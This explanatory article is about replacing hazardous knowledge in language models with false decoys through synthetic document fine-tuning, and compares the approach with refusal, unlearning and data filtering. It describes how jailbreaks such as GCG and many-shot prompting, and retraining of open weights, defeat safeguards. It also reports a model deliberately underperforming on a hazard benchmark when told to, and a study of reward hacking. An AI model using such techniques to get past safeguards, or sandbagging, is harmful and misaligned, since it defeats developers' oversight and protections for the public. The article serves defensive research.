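# Replacing a language model's hazardous knowledge with false decoy information

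## Dangerous knowledge in language models and the ways to withhold it

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train them on enormous collections of documents, and the models learn much of their content. Some of it is hazardous knowledge, meaning technical information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological or chemical weapons. Developers train their models to decline questions about it, but people keep finding ways around the refusals. One proposed further safeguard is to replace the real knowledge with decoys, which are plausible but false pieces of technical information. Anyone who got past the refusal would then receive instructions that do not work.

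Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a small success with this idea in April 2025. A larger attempt by the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute failed later that year. There are also older ways to keep dangerous information from people, and much of the case for decoys depends on the shortcomings of those methods.

### How the knowledge gets in, and why refusal leaves it there

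Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and a training procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. It picks up facts through this process, without anyone entering them by hand. If thousands of passages mention that dough rises faster in a warm kitchen, the model predicts text about bread better once its weights encode that fact. It learns virology the same way, from journal articles and textbooks.

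*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for removing knowledge from models, describes facts as spread across many weights and entangled with one another, so that changing one can disturb unrelated ones. Models also memorise some rare passages, but they generalise much of what they know from many sources. Dangerous knowledge therefore can't simply be looked up and deleted like an entry in a database.

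Developers usually fine-tune the model instead, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Some of these examples show a dangerous request followed by a polite refusal, and the model learns to refuse similar requests. This changes how the model responds but seems to change little of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the study in which the attempt at decoys failed, quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay in place.

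A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. It may be a role-play, a long conversation that approaches the subject indirectly, or a string of odd characters found by a computer search. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, demonstrated the last kind on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. They reworded both so that Yi-34B, a publicly available model, refused to answer, then ran an automated search for text that would overcome the refusal. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps. The search added no knowledge of either subject to the model, so the answers must already have been in the weights.

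Refusals have become much harder to break since then, but an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released that September, includes a test that counts a defence as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. Suppose a model withstands 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance that it withstands 100 in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a developer can block the account, so the figure only illustrates why a very high refusal rate may still fall short.

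### Four responses and one cake

Suppose a bakery's secret to its cake is resting the batter overnight in the refrigerator and then baking it slowly at 150°C. The recipe leaked onto a few websites, and a language model was trained on them. The model's developer now wants to keep the recipe from a rival bakery that is willing to use a jailbreak.

A developer can train the model to refuse. If the hazardous knowledge were a bakery's secret recipe, the model would refuse most people who asked for it, but a rival who got past the refusal would get the full, real recipe. Refusal is still attractive because it takes little work and because a developer can relax it for people with a good reason to ask. A bakery inspector, for example, could use the same model with the restriction lifted.

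Developers can go further by erasing the knowledge after pretraining. In the most common approach, gradient-based unlearning, they alter the weights with a training objective that penalises or scrambles the model's processing of texts about the secret cake, while trying to preserve everything else. The rival then gets a useless answer, and its uselessness may well be obvious. When Li and colleagues repeated their search on a version of Yi-34B treated this way, the model produced gibberish. Researchers disagree about how much knowledge such methods remove and how much they only hide. Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed leaves a model equivalent to one that never saw the material.

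A third option is to filter the training data by removing the pages with the recipe before pretraining. The rival then gets the guess that a competent baker would make without having heard of this cake, perhaps 35 minutes at 180°C, which would make a decent sponge but not the bakery's. However, a model that understands baking in general can still follow a recipe that the rival found elsewhere and pasted into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use biological information supplied in this way. The developer also has to decide what to filter before pretraining, and changing that decision later means training again.

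To plant a decoy, the developer trains the model further on AI-written documents that all treat false information as true, a technique that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere call synthetic document fine-tuning. Suppose the protected knowledge is a cake recipe, and a rival baker asks the model for it. The model gives a fluent, confident recipe that omits the resting time and sets the oven to 220°C. The cake burns outside and stays wet in the middle, and the rival cannot easily tell whether the recipe or the baking was at fault. Gibberish would have sent the rival to look elsewhere at once, but with a decoy the rival may first waste a week and a lot of ingredients. The same recipe would also mislead an innocent home baker whose question the model did not refuse.

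The plan depends on the rival not noticing the mistake. The errors models already make by accident offer some indirect evidence that inexperienced users would not notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes exercises in which testers tried to develop biological and chemical threats with the model's help. The model made errors of scale and supplied figures that turned out to be guesses. Testers who knew how to challenge its recommendations tended to catch the errors, and the others more often carried them forward. However, the testers had no particular reason to suspect sabotage, and a rival who has heard that developers plant decoys might check more carefully.

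A developer can use more than one of the four methods. A filtered model can also refuse dangerous requests, and a model with decoys would almost certainly refuse first, so only users who got past the refusal would receive the false recipe.

### Attackers with prompts and attackers with the weights

How well these methods work depends on the attacker's access to the model. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and outsiders send it prompts and read its replies through a website or a programming interface. Some developers also sell a limited fine-tuning service, which gives customers slightly more access. The developer can screen prompts and replies, suspend accounts and repair a weakness once someone has found it.

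Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it without monitoring, and retrain it on anything. According to O'Brien and colleagues, further training can consistently undo the existing protections on such models within several hundred steps, often fewer. Even retraining for an innocent purpose, such as adapting a model to a company's own files, can remove them. Such retraining takes very little compute compared with pretraining. The heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, 10,000 steps on about 305 million fragments of text, took some 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors for a fairly small model. A larger model would require more compute. If someone finds a flaw after release, the developer cannot recall the copies.

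In terms of the cake, an attacker who holds the weights faces a different problem under each response.

| Response | When the developer acts | What the weights then hold | What the attacker would try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | After pretraining | The real recipe | Training the refusals away |
| Erasure | After pretraining | Perhaps the real recipe, suppressed | Relearning, a little further training to bring the recipe back |
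| Filtering | Before pretraining | No recipe | Finding the recipe elsewhere and supplying it |
| Decoys | After pretraining or in its last phase | The false recipe, perhaps with the real one beneath | Further training on accurate texts about baking |

Most of the technical disagreement is about the two "perhaps" entries. On a closed model, a decoy works if no prompt brings out the truth. On an open-weight model, it must also survive retraining, which is a much harder standard.

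The most capable models are closed, and their developers already take the biological risk seriously. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training trying to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not as a substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. As a precaution, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at its "High" level for biology and chemistry, which also concerns help for novices with known threats. Both companies supplement refusal training with classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions stricter refusals for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Anthropic lists vetted access for exempted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, rapid responses to new jailbreaks and security against theft of the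 weights, but it does not list decoys.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge by proxy

To test whether these methods work, researchers need to measure a model's hazardous knowledge, preferably without publishing that knowledge themselves. Most studies on erasing and filtering use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

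The exam is called a "proxy" because questions about real weapons-making would themselves be hazardous. The academics and consultants who wrote it aimed to test knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. For the secret cake, they would have asked what resting does to a batter in general rather than how long to rest this one. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team also withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues tested two models on these private questions and found scores close to those on the public ones, both before and after erasure. This suggests that the proxy measures hazardous knowledge reasonably well, at least for the fairly small models of that time.

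A model that knows nothing and picks among four options at random will get 25% right on average, so 25% is the floor and not a sign of partial knowledge. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score *s* is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75.

Zephyr-7B, one of the two models that Li and colleagues tested, scored 65.5% on the biology questions before erasure. By this estimate, it knew about 54% of the answers. A method that lowered its score to 25% without hurting its performance on other tasks would look like a complete success.

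But models do not guess blindly. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part. The formula would count this as knowing 28% of the answers, even though the method requires no biology. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions. One leaves out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the options together. Instead, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

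Low scores can also mislead. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a sample of 400 WMDP questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, although it still had the same knowledge. As Li and colleagues themselves point out, a high score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, judges a different benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, to be substantially more informative. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on its questions in their own specialities, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on Anthropic's version of the test.

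WMDP is also poorly suited to testing decoys, because its wrong options are fixed and will rarely include the decoy. A model trained to give 220°C as the cake's baking temperature, faced with options of 150, 165, 180 and 195, might pick more or less at random and score about the same as a model with no information about the cake. If the decoy did appear among the options, the model would choose it consistently, and its score could fall below the 25% expected from guessing. WMDP can therefore show that a model no longer gives the right answers, but researchers have to ask open questions and read the replies to learn whether it gives a convincing falsehood instead.

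## The case for decoys and the experiment behind it

An attacker who meets a refusal knows at once that the attempt has failed, and can reword the request until the model answers. An answer is normally good evidence that the attack worked, but decoys would make that evidence unreliable because the answer could be false. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, proposes decoys as a safeguard against misuse. It classes this as a form of unlearning, since the false knowledge is supposed to take priority over the true.

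### Refusals as feedback

A wrong answer can hinder an attacker far more than a refusal does. An attacker who is refused can reword the prompt in seconds, but one who gets a wrong answer may have to test it to discover the error. Testing a cake recipe takes an afternoon, and testing instructions for a weapon could take months and involve purchases that attract attention.

Decoys also don't have to replace every fact. Suppose a procedure depends on ten facts, and each has a 10% chance of being a decoy, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker has all ten right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An attacker who doesn't know which facts to doubt has to check all ten instead of looking up only the false ones.

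Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, give a mathematical version of the argument about feedback. They consider attackers who automate the work, with one program generating prompts and a second program, the judge, picking out the replies that look like successes. The attacker has time to check only a few of these by hand. Let *R* be the number of real successes the judge accepts and *F* the number of false ones. The share of accepted replies that are real is

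*η* = *R*/(*R* + *F*),

and if the attacker checks *K* of them, the chance of finding at least one real success is roughly 1 − (1 − *η*)^*K*.

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, and the developer's defences catch 990 of them and miss 10. If the model refuses the 990, the judge easily discards the refusals, *F* is close to zero, and nearly every remaining reply is a real success. If the system instead gives the 990 harmless replies that look like successes, and the judge accepts half of them as real, *F* is 495 and *η* is about 2%. An attacker who checks five of the accepted replies has about a 10% chance of finding a real success. Making ten times as many attempts would not improve *η*, because the fakes and the real successes would increase in proportion.

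In Soosahabi and Namsani's tests against three automated attack programs, misleading replies nearly eliminated verified attack successes. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a similar system. It writes a harmless reply on the attacker's topic, sometimes disguised in Morse code or another encoding, and rewrites it until a stand-in for the attacker's judge accepts it or the system runs out of attempts.

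These systems mislead only the attackers they detect. In the example, the 10 undetected attempts would still have produced accurate information. A decoy is stored in the model's weights and needs no detector, so it could make those 10 return false information too.

However, the evidence that misdirection works comes from fooling software. Soosahabi and Namsani chose replies that exploit automated judges, which often rely on tone and structure, and were not trying to deceive people. Their analysis also leaves out attackers who can easily check every reply, as anyone with a cookbook can check a cake's baking temperature. Decoys are therefore most useful where the true information is hard to find elsewhere and practical testing is slow.

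A developer also has to decide whether to disclose the decoys. Secret decoys can waste an attacker's time, but they can't discourage anyone from trying. If the developer announces that its models contain decoys without saying where, both attackers and honest users have reason to doubt even the accurate answers.

### Making the false documents

Wang and colleagues planted false information with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). They loosely say that a model "believes" a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. Among other claims, they tested bad baking tips, including setting the oven to 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C) and using frozen butter in the batter.

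The pipeline has six steps. The details about baking below are invented to show what each step might produce.

1. The researchers provide a universe context, a detailed description of an imagined world in which the false claim is true. For the cake, it could explain how professional kitchens settled on 450°F, why frozen butter suits such a hot oven and how long the cake takes.
2. From this they produce a short list of key facts, such as "professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F".
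3. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might naturally mention it online, such as a cookery-school handout, an oven manual or a newspaper food column.
4. The language model turns each type into several more specific ideas. In one food column, a reader complains about pale sponges, and the columnist blames an oven set to only 350°F.
5. The language model writes several documents for each idea.
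6. It then criticises and rewrites each draft, to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

The universe context is long because one false claim raises questions about others. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study that shares two authors with the first, gives the example of a world in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The writer has to decide whether a year on Earth would still be the same length, or the documents will give different answers. Baking a cake at 450°F raises the same kind of question about baking time. For hazardous knowledge, the writer probably needs real expertise, since a false procedure must be consistent enough to convince someone who knows a little about the subject.

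The pipeline branches at each step, so one description produces a large collection of documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which uses an adapted version of the pipeline for another purpose, starts from 11 key facts, with 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. The researchers asked for between 1 and 10 documents per idea, which would produce about 180,000 documents if every number in that range were equally likely.

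### Training on them

Wang and colleagues usually trained on about 40,000 documents, though the number ranged from 10,000 to 80,000. The main model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, and it went through the collection once (one "epoch"). As in pretraining, the procedure makes each fragment *x*ₜ of a document more probable given the ones before it, by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss

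*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

If thousands of documents put a false temperature, "450", after "preheat the oven to", training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights to make that continuation more likely. The model uses the same weights when it answers users, so the false temperature also appears in its recipes, even though nothing in this training resembles a user asking a question.

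On the open-weight models they tested, Wang and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a method that needs less compute. It leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*. The rank *r* sets how thin *B* and *A* are. Wang and colleagues used a rank of 64, which gives the correction to an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix about one million adjustable numbers, compared with 67 million in *W*. Slocum and colleagues found that even a rank of 1 could implant false claims well, provided they trained on the documents ten times instead of once.

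The documents are cheap to generate. Slocum and colleagues' documents averaged about 500 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), so 40,000 of them came to about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about $80 per topic with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with a cheaper OpenAI model.

A developer could try simpler ways to implant a falsehood. One is to state the false claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but Slocum and colleagues found that models tended to abandon these claims when challenged. They also tried a technique that edits particular associations inside the network. It can replace "350°F" with "450°F" as the temperature for cakes, but it worked poorly on claims with several connected parts, which technical procedures usually have.

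### Consistency and the corrected result

Wang and colleagues originally reported that the revision step greatly increased how strongly models adopted the false claims, and that for some claims it determined whether models adopted them at all. On 20 June 2025 they added a correction to their post, explaining that a bug had kept the universe context from the language model that wrote the first drafts, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, the benefit of revision was more modest. They said their other results were unchanged.

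Some of the faulty drafts contained unfilled placeholders for names, and others stated the true fact. Revision removed these faults, but AI raters judged the revised documents less realistic than the drafts. Wang and colleagues concluded that the revised documents probably worked better because they were more consistent. In another test, they trained a model on a million tokens of reworded universe context, with no invented handouts or news articles around it. On their strictest measure, this worked about as well as a million tokens of finished documents.

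Contradictions may do damage because the loss function rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text. If one document in twenty mistakenly gives the cake's real temperature, an ideal predictor will give that temperature one time in twenty. Someone who asked 20 times would then have a 64% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real models don't track frequencies this neatly, but an attacker who can ask many times needs to get the real answer only once.

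Slocum and colleagues later tested more carefully which qualities of the documents mattered. They had Claude revise poor documents to improve one quality at a time. Consistency with the universe context and clear, direct statement of the claim both helped a great deal, while realism mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. One round of revision helped, but a second had no effect or made the results slightly worse.

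Slocum and colleagues varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate the documents while keeping the total at 40,000. More varied documents hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but they made it much more likely to apply the false claim in indirect tasks, such as writing the software for a smart oven. A developer planting decoys would need that variety because an attacker may never ask for the protected information directly. For example, a rival who can't get the recipe might ask for a shopping list and an oven schedule instead.

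### The April 2025 experiment

Wang and colleagues tested decoys on four dangerous subjects: making the poison ricin, making methamphetamine, making a Molotov cocktail, and breaking into a BSL-4 laboratory, the type with the strictest biological containment. They fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents containing false information about these subjects. When they asked directly for help, the altered models at first still refused, as intended, instead of giving the false information.

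They next attacked both the original model and the altered ones with many-shot jailbreaking, using 400 examples in the prompt. Once jailbroken, the altered models almost always gave the false information. The models had presumably learned true information about at least some of these subjects in pretraining, but the new training usually overrode it.

This was a success for the basic idea, though some of the four subjects test it better than others. Ricin is the closest to the weapons that worry developers most. The general idea of a Molotov cocktail is widely known, and breaking into a laboratory depends more on local circumstances than on scientific knowledge. Few adults would believe the sample answer that Wang and colleagues published for the Molotov cocktail. It shows that the model gave the planted falsehood when jailbroken, but it would be a poor test of whether an attacker would believe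 a decoy.

The second attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), automatically searches for text that makes a model comply. Wang and colleagues ran it for 250 steps. It failed to jailbreak the original Claude 3.5 Haiku but succeeded against the altered models, which then gave the false information every time. They considered this result less interesting because they had no jailbroken answers from the original model to compare with the false ones. But it also suggests that planting the decoys had made the models easier to jailbreak.

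The model's score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests used to test a model's safeguards, also fell from 0.96 to 0.90 after the training on false information. In this experiment, a higher score meant safer behaviour. Wang and colleagues described the altered models as slightly more harmful, with roughly the same capabilities overall.

### The cost to refusals

The six-point fall may be large relative to the initial number of failures. If the score is the share of harmful requests a model handles safely, failures rose from 4 in 100 to 10 in 100. This reading is only approximate because HarmBench grades the content of replies.

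Weaker refusals may do little harm on the four subjects with decoys, since the attacker mostly gets false answers. But HarmBench also covers many subjects without decoys, and an attacker who got past the refusal on one of those would still get whatever real information the model had.

Suppose 4% of harmful requests got true and dangerous answers before the decoys were added. With the decoys, 10% get past the refusal, but a share *x* of these concern subjects on which the decoy never fails. Attackers then get true answers to 10% × (1 − *x*) of harmful requests, which is below 4% only if *x* is greater than 60%. Four subjects would probably not cover that much of what attackers ask for. The trade-off would be better if the decoys protected the few subjects that could lead to mass casualties, since failures on those subjects matter far more than most.

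Wang and colleagues did not establish why the refusals weakened. One plausible cause is fine-tuning itself, which can weaken refusals almost regardless of its content, as O'Brien and colleagues noted of open-weight models adapted for harmless purposes. Another is that the false documents discuss dangerous subjects freely, which may teach the model that such text is normal. In either case, a developer could try repeating the refusal training afterwards.

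A developer could also plant the decoys earlier, after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning, the stage that shapes a model's conduct. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models at this point on synthetic documents discussing the written specification of how the model should behave. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* followed the same order with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Neither project planted decoys. If the order works for decoys too, refusal training would come last, so no later training would weaken it. But the decoys would have to survive much more training.

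### What the experiment did not test

Both attacks were designed to defeat refusals, not decoys. An attacker who suspected that the answers were false would behave differently, perhaps by asking the same question in many ways or challenging the model to find errors in its reply. Wang and colleagues put some pressure of this kind on other implanted claims, such as the baking tips, and found that models adopted all but the most implausible. They did not report doing so for the four dangerous subjects.

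They acknowledged many of the gaps. They had not tested whether malicious users could compare the model's answers with other sources or get the true information out of it another way. They also did not know whether a model with access to tools could still help them. A model that can search the web might find the correct recipe and follow it, whatever its weights contain. Over a long task, it might also find evidence against the decoy and gradually correct itself.

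The experiment also did not test attackers who have the weights and can retrain the model. Wang and colleagues named robustness to further training as a stricter test for future work. Other claims they had implanted in models survived fine-tuning on unrelated mathematical reasoning, but an attacker would choose training data relevant to the subject.

No human tried to use the false answers, so we don't know how often a novice would have noticed that they were false, or whether some also contained useful true details. Wang and colleagues also did not compare decoys with gradient-based unlearning or data filtering on the same subjects, so the experiment can't show that decoys work better than either.

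Claude 3.5 Haiku is also far less capable than the models of late 2026. In their broader tests, Wang and colleagues found that implanting claims worked about equally well on three Claude models of increasing capability, but they warned that more advanced models might recover the truth, including by knowing about the technique. They advised caution about using SDF outside research, partly on ethical grounds.

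### Changes to the recipe since 2025

Later researchers have mostly used SDF to study how models behave, and few have planted decoys, but their experience helps show what a decoy programme would involve. Slocum and colleagues found that false claims usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports good recall after about one million tokens. The team typically used two million, split over 1,000 longer documents, and found that the exact training settings mattered little if the number of tokens per fact and the total change in the weights stayed the same.

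That is a tenth of the tokens in Slocum and colleagues' usual collection. But a decoy has to meet a harder standard than recall. A model may repeat a false temperature when asked and still give the right one under pressure. Slocum and colleagues found that larger collections continued to help on harder tests and with less plausible claims. For plausible claims, they could train repeatedly on a much smaller set of documents without losing much. Most decoys would presumably be plausible, since they are meant to fool people.

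Too much training on one subject can make a model bring it up unprompted. In the baking example, someone who asked about cleaning an oven might get a remark about baking cakes at 450°F. This would be a serious fault in a decoy, which should appear only when somebody asks for the dangerous information. Slocum and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss calculation. The model still absorbed the claim, but it learned to raise the subject after the tag, which ordinary users would never type.

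They reported that these measures did not greatly weaken the false claims. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes more of a trade-off. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text made the implanted subject less prominent inside the model, but also affected how firmly the model held the claim. *Propensities Please* used neither the tag nor the ordinary text. A developer planting decoys would probably need both, and would have to check that they had not weakened the false answers.

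Covering many subjects is also difficult because the usual method needs a separate training run for each claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to replace these with a single run. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about many false facts, placing each fact before its document, so that the model would treat any new fact in its prompt as something it already knew. The result came close to ordinary SDF on some tests and fell short on others, and it improved with more training facts. A developer could then change the model's decoys by editing hidden instructions, but this would be little use for an open-weight model, since anyone running it could delete the instructions.

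Using more documents and newer models to write them does not guarantee success. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers used Claude models from 2025 and 2026 to generate about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, and filtered the document types and ideas for variety. The documents described a world in which people saw reward hacking, meaning gaming the tests used in training, as helpful to AI safety. The researchers hoped that a model with this belief could learn to game tests without its behaviour getting worse in other ways, but the training did not provide that protection. A decoy is simpler because it only has to change the information in an answer. Even so, the result is a reason to test how an altered model behaves in realistic tasks, as well as whether it can repeat the false claim.

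## The case for erasing the knowledge instead

Many researchers would rather leave a model ignorant of a dangerous subject than misinformed about it. Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP benchmark, argue that jailbreaking a model does little for an attacker if the model lacks the knowledge. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, describe the ideal as a model that behaves as though it had never learned the information. A developer could get exactly that model only by retraining from scratch without the relevant documents. Developers use erasure to try to approximate it, and they can keep the unaltered version for vetted researchers who need it.

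### What each method trains the model to do

Erasure usually needs a forget set, such as passages about the bakery's secret cake, and a retain set of text on which the model should perform as before. Let *θ* stand for the model's weights, and let *p*_θ(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives to a text *y* after a prompt *x*. The ordinary training loss on the forget set is

*ℓ*_F(*θ*) = average over the forget set of −log *p*_θ(*y* | *x*).

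This number is small when the model predicts the recipe well. *ℓ*_R(*θ*) is the same quantity for the retain set.

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses the sign and minimises

*L*_GA = −*ℓ*_F(*θ*).

Each training step therefore makes the true recipe less probable. But this loss has no minimum, because log *p* falls without limit as *p* approaches zero. Another problem is that gradient ascent pushes weakly on what the model knows best and hard on what it has already lost. The network scores each possible next fragment and converts the scores into probabilities, and the push on the correct fragment's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. That quantity is 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the oven temperature and 0.99 once its confidence has dropped to 1%.

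Gradient ascent can severely damage a model. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to remove facts about particular people from a small Llama model. When asked about the professions of one man's parents, the model repeated the word "always" hundreds of times. This reply got a perfect score on the usual automatic measures of forgetting.

Gradient difference adds a term to protect everything else:

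*L*_GD = −*ℓ*_F(*θ*) + *λ* *ℓ*_R(*θ*).

The number *λ* sets how much the retain set counts. In practice the first term tends to dominate. When Li, Wang and colleagues used this method on Zephyr-7B, the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a general exam with the same four-option format, also fell, from 58% to 43%.

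Li and colleagues designed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to do less damage. It works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Its loss, averaged over the fragments of text in each set, is

*L*_RMU = ‖*M*(*t*_F) − *c***u**‖² + *α*‖*M*(*t*_R) − *M*₀(*t*_R)‖².

Here *M*(*t*) is the list of activations at one chosen layer when the altered model reads fragment *t*, and *M*₀(*t*) is the same list in a frozen copy of the original. The fragment *t*_F comes from the forget set and *t*_R from the retain set. The vector **u** is a fixed random direction, and *c* sets how far to push the activations along it. The double bars with the exponent denote squared distance, and *α* weights the second term against the first.

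The first term moves the activations for cake recipes towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for other text where they were. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that later layers have difficulty processing activations of unusual size. The training changes weights in only three layers. It lowered Yi-34B's biology score from 75.3% to 30.7% and its MMLU score only from 72.6% to 70.6%, though scores in the closest harmless subjects fell much more than the overall MMLU score.

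Neither approach specifies what the model should say afterwards. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of one answer but doesn't control which other outputs become more likely. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, say this is why it produces both gibberish and invented answers. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of RMU. An "erased" model may therefore also mislead people, with falsehoods that nobody has chosen or checked.

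Decoy training specifies the answer completely. Its objective is the ordinary loss, calculated on a collection of false documents, D:

*L*_decoy = *ℓ*_D(*θ*).

The true recipe doesn't appear in the formula. The true temperature becomes less probable only because the false one becomes more probable in the same place and the probabilities have to add up to 100%. The training pressure also weakens as the model learns the falsehood, because 1 − *p* shrinks as *p* grows. This makes decoy training more stable than gradient ascent, but the loss never directly penalizes the original knowledge.

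### Uncertainty on a single question

The two aims lead to very different results on a multiple-choice question. Suppose the question asks for the cake's baking temperature and offers four options. If the model gives option *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, its uncertainty in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

The table shows four possible models.

| Model | 150°C (true) | 165°C | 180°C | 220°C (decoy) | Uncertainty |
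|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.24 bits |
| Ignorant | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 bits |
| With a decoy | 1% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 0.24 bits |
| With a leaky decoy | 8% | 1% | 1% | 90% | 0.56 bits |

Two bits is the maximum uncertainty for four options. The model with the decoy has exactly the same confidence as the original, but in a different answer. Someone who sees only its confidence can't tell the planted falsehood from real knowledge. Developers of decoys want this, but it is also why researchers who want the model to be ignorant don't regard the result as forgetting.

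On this question the decoy hides the truth better than ignorance does, since the leaky decoy model picks the true temperature 8% of the time and an ignorant model picks it 25% of the time. The advantage mostly disappears on open questions, where an ignorant model has thousands of possible answers to guess from. And if an attacker learns that 220°C is wrong and removes it from the list, the leaky decoy model gives the true answer 80% of the time, because that answer held 8 of the remaining 10 percentage points.

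### Generic answers in place of Harry Potter

One early attempt at erasure was partway between making a model ignorant and teaching it decoys. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter novels. They first considered reversing the loss, which would penalise the model for predicting the novels' text correctly, and explained why this would work poorly. Predicting most words in a novel depends on general knowledge of English. If a character says "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", penalising "Harry" may damage the model's understanding of how people introduce themselves. If training makes "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model will switch to "Hermione".

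They instead trained the model to predict what a model that had never read the books would predict at each point. They estimated these generic predictions in two ways and combined the results.

For the first, GPT-4 listed about 1,500 distinctive terms from the books with ordinary substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. The researchers replaced the terms in each passage, ran the unaltered model on the result and recorded its predictions. For the second, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became more inclined to answer with Harry Potter details. Any word whose score rose in this copy was probably connected with the books. They corrected the scores with

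*v*_generic = *v*_baseline − *α* max(0, *v*_reinforced − *v*_baseline),

where *v*_baseline holds the original model's scores for every possible next fragment, *v*_reinforced holds those of the further-trained copy, and *α*, which they set to 5, controls the size of the penalty. In the combined version, the predictions on the substituted text take the place of the baseline scores. Finally, they trained the model on the original passages with the highest-scoring generic words as the correct answers.

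Erasing a language model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 184,000 processor-hours for pretraining. The model's score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its results on common benchmarks fell slightly. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described a British actor, writer and director.

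That answer sounds much like a decoy. The training produced a confident statement about a person who doesn't exist, even though the researchers had not chosen the falsehood or invented consistent details to support it. This can happen because generic substitutes are guesses, and a fluent model often states guesses as facts.

The model also retained some knowledge of the books. Eldan and Russinovich found that it could still supply the novels' insult for people with non-magical parents, and they released the model so that others could look for more traces. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter and two near misses with only ten prompts. In one reply, the model correctly connected "muggle" with the series but named Terry Pratchett as its author. In another, it invented a villain called "Voldemar Grunther".

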